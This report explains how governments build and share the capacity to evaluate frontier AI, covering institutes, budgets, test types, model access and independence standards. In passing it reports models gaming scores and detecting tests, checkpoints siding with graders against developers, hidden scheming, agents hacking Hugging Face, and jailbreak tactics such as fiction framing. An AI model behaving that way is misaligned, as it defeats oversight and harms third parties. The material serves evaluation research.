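# How countries build and share the capacity to evaluate frontier AI risks

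## What frontier model evaluation is and which governments can do it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering questions in biology, so its developer cannot list every use or misuse in advance. An evaluation is a set of tasks and a scoring rule that a tester uses to measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Developers evaluate their own models before release. Since 2023, some governments have set up national institutes to do part of this testing themselves.

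Test results already affect what reaches the public. In 2025, several companies' pre-release tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies added safeguards to stop the models from giving harmful help, according to the second *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### Why a government would run its own tests

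One reason for governments to evaluate models themselves is that developers have a commercial interest in the results. A company that finds a dangerous ability a week before a launch has to weigh the finding against the launch. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that public institutes are free of this financial self-interest. It compares them with the US road safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings. The comparison is a little generous to the institutes, since the road safety agency also sets national standards, while most AI institutes test what developers agree to show them.

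Developers' own commitments are also mostly voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues found that only a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law. To check whether a company kept to its framework, a government needs staff who can read the company's test report critically, a skill people mostly learn by running tests.

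Models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in the scoring, so government testers, like developers, can miss a dangerous ability before release. Adding a second tester doesn't solve this problem, but it brings tasks and settings that the developer did not choose, which makes it less likely that both will miss the same thing.

Private evaluators are another option. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported for the US broadcaster NPR that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while many questions remained about the state of the science and the field's independence. A public institute resolves the concern about independence only if its own government doesn't interfere with it, and whether the US government is interfering is now disputed.

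### The main kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester helps it to do its best. A typical test gives the model a program with a known security flaw and checks whether it can exploit the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. The tester first adjusts the prompts, tools and settings so that the score reflects the model's real ability, a step known as capability elicitation. If elicitation is poor, a low score is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the test is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between them.

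Safeguard tests check whether the developer's protections work. The tester might disguise a request for weapons instructions as a scene in a novel, or spread it over ten innocent-looking questions, and count how often the model complies. The result is independent of the model's capabilities, so a model that can answer detailed questions about pathogens may still reliably refuse to.

Propensity is how a model tends to behave when it has a choice. To test it, an evaluator could set a programming task that the model can pass either by fixing the code or by tampering with the checks that grade it, and record how often it tampers. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studies this as part of its work on alignment, which it describes as how reliably AI systems behave as intended. These tests are least reliable when a model detects that it is being tested, because the evaluator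 wants to measure how it behaves in situations that appear unmonitored.

An agent is a model that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps to finish a task. An agent test might put one at the edge of a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and record how far it gets towards the machine that holds the valuable data. Agent tests are defined by their set-up rather than by what they measure, so they overlap with the other categories. The same range can test both what an agent is able to do and whether it stays within its instructions.

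In a human-uplift test, the evaluator randomly splits volunteers into two groups, gives both the same task, and lets only one group use the model. Uplift is the success rate with the model minus the success rate without it. If 40 of 100 people finish with the model and 25 of 100 finish with only a search engine, the uplift is 15 percentage points. With ten people in each group, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so these studies need larger groups, which is one reason they cost so much more than automated ones. The methods are still unsettled. The US testing body has published draft practices for measuring uplift, and its parent agency, the standards agency NIST, is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

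### Scoring, and what the tester can get hold of

A program can easily score some answers, by checking whether a number is right or a hidden text matches. A page of advice on growing a bacterium is harder to score. Experts can grade it, but this is slow and expensive. The tester can instead use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and written marking instructions, and returns a score, perhaps with reasons. It can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon, but it can also misread an unfamiliar language or give an answer a higher score for sounding confident. Careful testers therefore have humans grade a sample and measure how often the judge agrees with them. They also keep a held-out set of test items, which nobody looks at while tuning the settings and which are used only for the reported result. Otherwise the tester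 may be measuring how well the settings fit the questions used to tune them.

Who can test a model depends on how its developer releases it. A closed model runs on the developer's own computers, and outsiders send it requests over the internet. After release, a government can buy access like any customer. To test earlier, it needs pre-deployment access, which is the developer's permission to use the model before the public can. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on suitable hardware without permission. The US body tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro in April 2026, and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. But testing an open-weight model after release may be too late to prevent harm, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer cannot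 recall the copies.

### The international Network

The UK and the US announced the first national institutes at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Japan, Singapore and the European Union followed in early 2024. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes based on it. CSIS noted that the statement set no specific goals or mechanisms, and said only that cooperation "may include" such things as coordinating research, sharing information and developing evaluations together. Italy and Germany signed the statement but did not become founding members of the network. Kenya was the last founding member to join, that September.

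The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and have since tested the same models in parallel and published some of the results. In 2025 they settled their priorities and governance at a meeting in Vancouver, and that December the US body hosted them in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

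In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The UK is its coordinator for 2026. The new name drops the word "safety", and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a matching change of focus towards the science that underpins evaluation. Members with different politics can still work together on that science. The US takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

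The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, again beside a machine learning conference, and completed its first best-practice document at about the same time. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the document. The guidance tells third-party evaluators how to define objectives, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, elicit capability, and log and debug a run. It builds on a US draft about automated testing of language models and agents, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The members plan further guidance, especially on agents. The Seoul meeting appears to be their most recent as of early December 2026.

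The Network is based on a statement of intent and has no legal powers, so it cannot make a developer hand over a model or make a member run a test. It produces advice and shared research. Individual members may have legal powers at home. The EU's representative, the AI Office, is also responsible for drawing up codes of practice for frontier developers under the EU's AI Act.

### Budgets, staff and powers

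Membership is weak evidence that a government can test a frontier model. The table compares five members. The UK figures come from UK AISI and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Canadian figures come from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the responsible minister. The US mandate comes from NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the US budget figure from an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

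| Member | Budget | Staff | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff | None stated; access by agreement |
| United States | $10 million a year | Not stated | None stated; voluntary agreements |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | Not stated | None stated |
| Singapore | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
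| Kenya | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means only that the sources used here don't give the information. The UK and US accounts of the Network, for example, name Singapore and Kenya as members without giving a budget, headcount or powers for either, but the Singaporean and Kenyan governments may well publish these details elsewhere.

The UK institute is the best documented of the five and probably the strongest. By July 2026 it had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major frontier developers, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT (2026). A minister told the House of Lords that it was also one of only a handful of organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). All of this depends on the developers' consent. In October the government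 said it would consider stronger legal protections, including how to identify and report serious AI incidents (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). None of those measures would by itself give the institute a right to test a model.

The US body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, and an executive order of 29 September 2026 has spread its use through the government. NASA, for example, has revised its public explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024), to use the term. The Canadian institute also uses the abbreviation CAISI, so in older documents it can refer to either body.

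The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, but most of the leading developers are American and it has access to them. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. The center's mandate singles out cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", a duty that is unusual for a testing laboratory and awkward for a member of the Network.

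The centre's leadership is unsettled. A director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, with a White House official attributing the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that findings could now be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

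Outsiders have little evidence for judging this. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, found that it had disclosed neither the document nor the metrics. That month Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems. The centre did publish the uplift draft under its new name, but the draft offers guidance on how to test rather than test results. In June a House committee approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

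Canada has built something closer to a research programme. Its C$50 million budget averages C$10 million a year. The institute is a small office inside the innovation ministry, and other organisations do most of the work. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research manages grants to academics, and the National Research Council carries out government-directed projects, 13 so far, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous agents. The institute has an agreement with one developer, the Canadian company Cohere. It has also contributed the Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu work to the Network's multilingual tests, which Singapore and the UK lead. This kind of testing does not require early access to unreleased models, and it is the more realistic place for most governments to start.

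## Choosing what to measure with few staff and little money

Even the UK institute cannot test every model for every risk, and an institute with eight people has to leave nearly everything out. INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security, published *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?* in 2026. According to UK AISI, INESIA recommends that evaluators first settle what decision the work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. It then recommends starting with light tests, going deeper only where those show a signal, and reporting the limits of the work. The Network's guidance also recommends checking whether someone else has already measured the same thing, which may save the most money.

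### From a decision to a test

A health minister has to decide by a set date whether clinics can use a particular chatbot from March, whereas no particular person has to act on the question "Is this model dangerous?" *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk about the work of the US research organisation RAND, advises evaluators to tie their tests to policymakers' existing concerns and powers, such as export controls. A small country rarely controls the export of anything that AI developers need, but it controls what its ministries buy, what its banks must do about fraud and how quickly its agencies must patch their computers. A test is most likely to be useful for decisions like these.

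The institute and the minister then agree which result would change the decision, and write it down before anyone runs the test. For example, the clinics get the chatbot if it misses fewer than one in 100 emergencies, and wait otherwise. If the ministry would go ahead whatever the score, the test is not worth paying for. Setting the threshold is hard when there is no standard to copy. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends listing the failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a human doing the same job.

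Before designing a test, the institute looks for a published result. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice document from the Network (NAAIMES), recommends surveying public benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator records what it is meant to measure, how hard it is, what it costs to run, whether its questions may have leaked into training data, and whether others have reported scores on it.

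A reported score is usable only if its publisher discloses enough about the evaluation behind it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian institute, lists the minimum: the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflicts of interest. The uncertainty can be large. In the post's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better. A minister choosing between the two models should choose by price or ask for a test with many more questions.

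If nobody has published a usable result, the institute starts with a cheap, simplified test. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) explain in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* how this can make an expensive test unnecessary. A model that clearly fails a simplified version of a task will probably fail the real one too, so the evaluator can stop. If the model passes or the result is ambiguous, the evaluator moves on to a more realistic test.

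Three benchmarks for finding and exploiting software flaws differ in cost, realism and statistical reliability. HonestCyberEval shows the model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. It is cheap to run, and a failure is informative, but a success is only a weak sign of danger. BountyBench is closer to security experts' working conditions and covers more stages of an attack, but evaluators have to set up several connected systems. CyberGym has the most reliable results statistically because its set of flaws is the largest and most varied, but it also appears to cost the most. The strongest models will probably pass HonestCyberEval, so using it as a first screen saves more work on smaller models, such as those a local company might run on its own machines.

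Mougan and colleagues wrote about the burden that EU regulators place on developers. Under EU law, a requirement must be suitable, necessary and balanced. They call a test suitable if it is realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous and sensitive enough to detect real changes in performance. It is necessary if no other test gives at least as much information for a smaller burden, and balanced if the burden does not clearly outweigh the information. An institute can make the same comparisons by replacing the developer's burden with its own money and staff time. NAAIMES refers readers to the paper for advice on working with limited resources, but the paper gives no formula for weighing information against burden, which Mougan and colleagues acknowledge is an unsolved problem and partly a matter of judgement.

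In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests can understate models' cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails with a small computing budget may succeed with a larger one, so it is safer to cut the number of tasks than the budget for each attempt. If a model fails all of 30 representative tasks with a generous budget for each, the evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate on such tasks is below about 10%. That may be enough evidence to stop testing, unless the danger comes from attackers who can try hundreds of times and need only one success.

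Nobody has settled which steps an evaluator with few resources may skip. NAAIMES leaves open what such evaluators should prioritise, and whether versions of a test that use less computing power count as good practice. The Network did set one minimum in February 2026, as UK AISI reported: evaluators should check the quality of their work even when resources are limited, for example by analysing transcripts of what the model did. Testing fewer models is a safer way to save resources than skipping that check, because an unnoticed bug can make every score wrong.

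### What to borrow and what to measure at home

An institute can reuse most results from elsewhere on a model's general capability, because a model that can find a flaw in widely used server software in London can also find it in Nairobi. The institute does have to check that the model is the same in practice, since NAAIMES warns that hosting companies may serve one model with materially different capabilities. It must also work out how exposed its own country is. A foreign report can show that models can exploit a certain flaw, but someone at home has to count the hospitals that still run the affected software.

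Results on safeguards and everyday performance transfer less well, because they depend on who uses the system and in what language. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe three academic audits of commercial face and speech recognition in India. In all three, services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices. Those systems were narrower than today's frontier models, so the gap may now be smaller, but a government won't know until someone tests the models in its own languages.

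Countries also need to test models for the ways people use them locally. The Singapore institute points out that a general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, while the same model in a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is building a large benchmark on Singapore law with the American data company Scale AI (2026), which makes sense because few other countries have a reason to pay for one.

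A useful local test can be quite simple. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, from the poverty research centre J-PAL, gives the example of a health helpline. Evaluators write ideal replies to typical messages in advance, then score the helpline's actual replies for relevance, empathy and completeness, which requires local nurses more than machine-learning engineers. In one message, a user writes that she has had a headache and vomiting since the previous morning and can't see properly. In pregnancy these can be danger signs, and the ideal reply connects her with a nurse.

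A fraud benchmark written abroad is unlikely to include a fake message from the main local mobile-money service, even if that is the scam the country's citizens receive most often.

### Dividing the work between countries

Countries could save more by agreeing in advance who will measure what. *AI Safety Institutes* (2024), a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that institutes might specialise by theme or region. One country might test cyber capability for everyone while another tests biology, or the split might be regional, with Kenya covering Swahili and Singapore covering Malay. Each institute would gain deeper expertise and spend less time repeating the others' work.

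The post also lists obstacles. Findings can be commercially sensitive or affect national security, the institutes have different legal mandates, and some countries lack the money and expertise to evaluate the latest models. Some security tests are open only to government bodies cleared to handle secret information, so the country that runs them may be unable to share them with its partners.

That becomes a serious weakness when a partner withdraws. A member can also stop contributing without leaving the Network. The US centre, for example, is still a member but no longer publishes its reports on particular AI systems. If the others had relied on it for biology, they would have to hire specialists, negotiate access with developers and write new tests to replace its results. A regional split is less fragile, because neighbouring countries often share a language and one can take over from another.

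The obvious precaution is to give each theme to two countries and have both keep the tasks and the code. If each of the Network's ten members took one theme, together they could cover five. This would cost more than giving each theme to one country, but far less than having every member test everything.

### Frontier risks and present harms

Some critics doubt that poorer countries should build institutes on the British and American model. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that these institutes study what frontier models might do, while hardly anyone checks the AI systems that governments already use on their citizens. They found fewer than 20 independent audits and assessments of AI systems published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

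The few audits that exist have found serious problems. One Latin American government used a system that scored 3.9 million children to predict which were at risk, and auditors found that in practice it detected poverty. Their report, delivered in March 2020, has never been published. In Buenos Aires, court-ordered examinations showed that a facial recognition system for finding fugitives had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

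The critics' case is strongest where skilled staff are scarce. Rich countries have other ways to scrutinize AI systems in use, and a frontier institute adds to them. In a country without them, the institute may employ most of the people who can test AI systems, so assigning engineers to bioweapons risk leaves fewer to examine the systems used in child welfare.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have an interest in the outcome, since their organisation, Eticas, carries out audits of this kind. They also wrongly attribute the *International AI Safety Report* to the Network and understate what the institutes do about systems in use. The Singapore institute's guidance, for example, covers testing deployed applications and calls for monitoring them afterwards. But even if they missed half of the published audits, the total would still be tiny.

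The opposing argument is that frontier AI can harm a country that neither builds nor buys it. A criminal can use a model to attack a hospital's computers in another country, and an engineered pathogen would cross borders. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes frontier risks as universal but unequal in their effects, and says the harm could be worse in African communities, which have fewer resources to cope with it. Foreign models have already been used in African politics. OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a self-described youth organisation in Ghana that had used ChatGPT to write comments around the presidential election.

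A government also needs people who understand frontier tests to judge whether a foreign warning applies to it, or to influence the standards that other countries write. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Their proposals draw on both sides of the dispute. They call for an African AI safety institute, as well as benchmarks in more than 25 African languages and protection for the people most exposed to social and economic harm.

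The two sides disagree less about the harms than about what a poor country should do with its few testers. A country exposed to cyberattacks from abroad needs good information and defences, but it doesn't necessarily need to repeat a test the UK institute has already run. A first audit of a welfare algorithm could add much more than a tenth test of one model's cyber skills. The critics are therefore probably right about where most of a poor country's testing money should go, as long as richer countries keep publishing frontier results. Those countries might stop, so it is worth keeping one or two people who can interpret the results and rerun a test.

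### An invented example

Suppose an institute has eight staff and $300,000 a year for testing, with salaries paid separately. The country and any costs without a named source are invented. The communications minister must decide by June whether to approve a chatbot, built on a foreign frontier model, for a government advice line in English and two local languages. The head of the cyber-defence agency must decide whether to cut the deadline for patching government computers from 30 days to seven. The institute is considering three projects.

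| Project | Decision it would inform | Usable result already published? | Cost | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-language safeguard test | Whether to approve the chatbot | No | $5,000 for a light test, $41,000 for a full one | 3 for four months |
| Rerun of a public cyber benchmark | Patching deadline | Yes, abroad | $25,000 | 2 for six weeks |
| Its own cyber range | Patching deadline | Yes, abroad | $240,000 | 5 for a year |

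The benchmark estimate assumes three runs on each of three models. It uses a price from Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), which puts a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, at up to $2,829 on a frontier model. A cyber benchmark could cost more. The head of the cyber-defence agency finds the foreign results convincing enough to shorten the deadline, and no plausible score from a rerun would reverse that. The range would cost ten times as much, could not plausibly reverse the decision either, and would not be ready until after it was made. It would be a better investment if the country's power stations used unusual control software that no foreign range included.

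Only the safeguard test remains, so staff write 60 requests for help with scams that imitate the national tax office and the mobile-money service, and put each to the chatbot in all three languages. They agree with the minister in advance that a gap of 10 percentage points between English and a local language will trigger the full test. The chatbot helps with 3 of the 60 scams in English and 15 in one of the local languages. The gap is 20 points, but with so few requests the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32, so the true gap could be below the threshold.

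The full test uses 500 new requests. Writing them costs $15,000, translation $20,000 and grading by two readers about $6,000. This time the chatbot helps with 6% of the scams in English and 21% in the weaker language, a gap of 15 points with an interval of about 11 to 19. The results in the other local language are not meaningfully different from those in English. The minister approves the advice line in those two languages and tells the supplier to fix the chatbot in the weaker language before offering it there. The institute states in its report that the test covered only scams and should not be taken as evidence about medical advice or election material.

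The two rounds cost $46,000. Part of the remaining $254,000 can pay for retests when the supplier updates the model, and for a first audit of an AI system the government already uses. The institute also sets aside enough for one small cyber rerun a year. The rerun does not affect the patching deadline, but it keeps two of the staff able to judge the foreign results the country relies on.

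## Getting people, computing power and access to models

The invented institute could run its scam test with only three staff and a chatbot its supplier already offered. Testing whether an unreleased model can plan a cyberattack requires engineers who can run agents safely, computers for the agents to work on, test items that have not leaked, and a developer willing to hand over the model early. Money alone won't buy the developer's consent, so it is usually the hardest of these to get.

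### Staff, test data, software and computing power

Much of the work in an evaluation happens before anyone runs a model. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a report by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, gives an example from India. A well-known English test for social bias covers race, gender and disability but omits caste. To adapt it, Indian evaluators checked the question templates by hand, and annotators confirmed that the revised templates made sense locally. The team then machine-translated the templates into seven Indian languages, had people check the translations, and wrote new metrics. Most of this work required people who know India well, with little need for powerful computers.

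The computing power an institute needs depends on whether the model it tests is closed or open-weight. An institute testing a closed model pays for each request and needs only ordinary computers. Dias puts the cost of this access at thousands of dollars. Testing an open-weight model requires specialised processors (GPUs). Dias reports that the US has 75% of the world's GPU clusters and China 15%, and that only 33 countries host data centres that can train or run AI models.

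Other governments can rent GPUs abroad, and a single test may cost little. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that the Network tested in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 405 gigabytes. A common data-centre GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least six GPUs, and a standard server has eight. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that server costs $4,000 for 200 hours and about $175,000 for a full year. The invented institute, with $300,000 a year for testing, could afford the 200 hours but should consider carefully whether to rent for the year, which would take more than half its budget.

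Test questions become less useful once a developer has seen them. Sending questions to a closed model reveals them to the company that runs it, and they may end up in the training data of a later model. An institute therefore needs a supply of unused questions and a way to keep the best ones private.

Software is the easiest resource to get, because larger institutes share theirs. Singapore has an open-source testing platform called Moonshot, and UK AISI presented its new Engineering Playbook to the Network in Seoul. An institute still needs people to install the software, adapt it and notice when it goes wrong.

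### What each level of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused aspects of access: how much of the model the evaluator can reach, how much the developer discloses about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. An evaluator can have a lot of one and little of another. A government might get an unreleased model only through a chat interface, or the full weights of a model released two years ago.

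Evaluators using a model's public interface send requests as any customer would. This access works well for testing the safeguards that users meet, comparing the model's behaviour across languages, and checking a product such as the advice-line chatbot. It is poorly suited to measuring dangerous capabilities, because a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen may still be able to. Limits on the number of requests can also leave evaluators with too few answers for a reliable result.

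To provide **an interface with safeguards off**, the developer supplies a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse, and switches off the separate filters on requests and answers. A low score is then much better evidence that the model lacks the ability than it would be with safeguards on. If this version answers 70% of detailed questions about pathogens correctly and the public version answers 2%, the government learns that the model would be dangerous without its safeguards and that public safety depends on how well they hold. Some developers also let the evaluator read the model's raw reasoning, which can help distinguish a refusal from a lack of ability.

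**Pre-deployment access.** Tests run before release can change whether the developer releases the model and with what safeguards. How much they find depends on how long evaluators have. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, a team can run the tests it already has, but it usually can't design new ones or rerun any that broke. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the public gets a different version from the one evaluators tested.

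Apollo wants outsiders to start even earlier. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo argues that a model's tendency to scheme, meaning to pursue its own goals while hiding them, could peak midway through training and then disappear from view. Evaluators would therefore test checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. In one scenario in an Apollo experiment on an OpenAI model, an earlier checkpoint sided with its grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late checkpoint did so 87% of the time. So checkpoints can differ a lot, but here the later one behaved worse, and a test of the finished model might have caught the problem anyway. Apollo also hopes to do this kind of work itself.

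**Weights and internals.** Charnock and colleagues call everything so far black-box access, since the evaluator sees only what goes into the model and what comes out. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) it might write next. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of never seeing it. With grey-box access, the evaluator can instead calculate the reply's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the reply has four tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, the result is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. This works only for wordings the evaluator thinks to check.

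Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the tester's own examples. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting doesn't reveal, and it is especially relevant if users will also be able to fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal activity while it runs, and look there for signs of deception or hidden abilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do all of this, but they usually don't get the training data, the developer's own test results or the details of its safeguards, any of which might explain a puzzling score.

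Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access and disclosure into three levels. They believe these levels match three standards that the EU's Code mentions but does not define.

| Level | Access and information | Suggested use | Standard in the EU's Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, minimal information | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box, substantial information | Models with a significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
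| AL3 | White-box, comprehensive information | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Developers reasonably worry about leaks. An evaluator with grey-box access might work out details of a model's design, and one with white-box access might recover some of its parameters. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and having the evaluator work through an interface.

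Hardware can now protect both the developer's and the evaluator's secrets during a test, at least for a small model. In August 2026 the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the cloud provider cannot read. Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run. Each could hide parts of its own code from the other, as long as those parts used only approved functions that could not reach the network. The hardware then certified which code it was running. Google's weights and AVERI's questions entered the enclave encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. The Singapore institute ran a second test of this kind with private questions about harmful content in Singapore.

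The test still required some trust in Google, because AVERI could not inspect all of the company's code and Google's services signed the hardware's certificate. According to MINT Research, most of the cost was in legal agreements and code review, while encryption added less than 5% to the computing. The model fitted on one GPU and had been on general release for a year, so nobody has yet shown that the method works for a new frontier model. Without such a method, a government with secret questions about weapons or cyberattacks usually has to show them to the developer or leave them out of the evaluation.

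### Who had early access in 2026, and on what terms

The US and the UK are the clearest cases. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Developers may supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Because they are not required to, the depth of testing could vary between companies. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI has also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

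The White House's voluntary framework covers the hacking capabilities of advanced American models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the text was still secret in September. Outsiders therefore can't check how long testers get with a model or what happens if they find something alarming.

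Britain's access to new models depends on American companies and, as became clear this year, on the American government. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute before release. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing a Telegraph report of 11 October, reports that the administration has since dropped the request. A request from another government was enough to put even the UK institute's early access in doubt, so a smaller institute should not plan its work around such access without a fallback.

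The EU is trying to secure access by law. Its AI Act mentions access through interfaces and other technical means, including source code. Draft rules would specify that these include model weights, the computers that host the model, and every level of access that a developer gives its own employees. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the draft in April, partly because clear rules would reduce the risk of long legal battles. The Code of Practice asks developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). A legal right to the weights would help an office much less if it had no staff who know how to use them.

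Elsewhere, an institute has to negotiate access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that an agreement cover four areas: access rights, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. Security terms might include company-managed laptops, activity logs and rules on who keeps the evaluator's notes. These terms can conflict with independence, because a developer that keeps the notes has some control over what the evaluator can later prove.

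The scope of the agreement deserves as much attention as the depth of access. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident for a report that the American evaluator METR published in August. They used about 1,300 transcripts, far more than most outsiders see, to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training, which is the question that matters most for preventing a repeat.

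### AEF-1, a minimum standard for independence

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. The launch notice, Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, names speakers from METR, RAND, AVERI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also names Conrad Stosz, the first author of AEF-1 and a former acting director of the US centre.

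*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. The evaluator needs sufficient technical access, which means at least open-ended queries and, if possible, the model's internals. It also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must be free to choose the scope and methods and to decide how to present the results, and it must be open about how it reached them.

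An institute can use these conditions as a checklist before it signs an agreement, but the word "sufficient" is open to interpretation. Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not specify when an evaluator needs each kind of access, so a developer could offer a week of black-box queries and claim to have complied. Adan and colleagues argue that the standard assumes an evaluator can get access in the first place, and that most of the organisations behind it already have the infrastructure it calls for.

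### Who controls an evaluation

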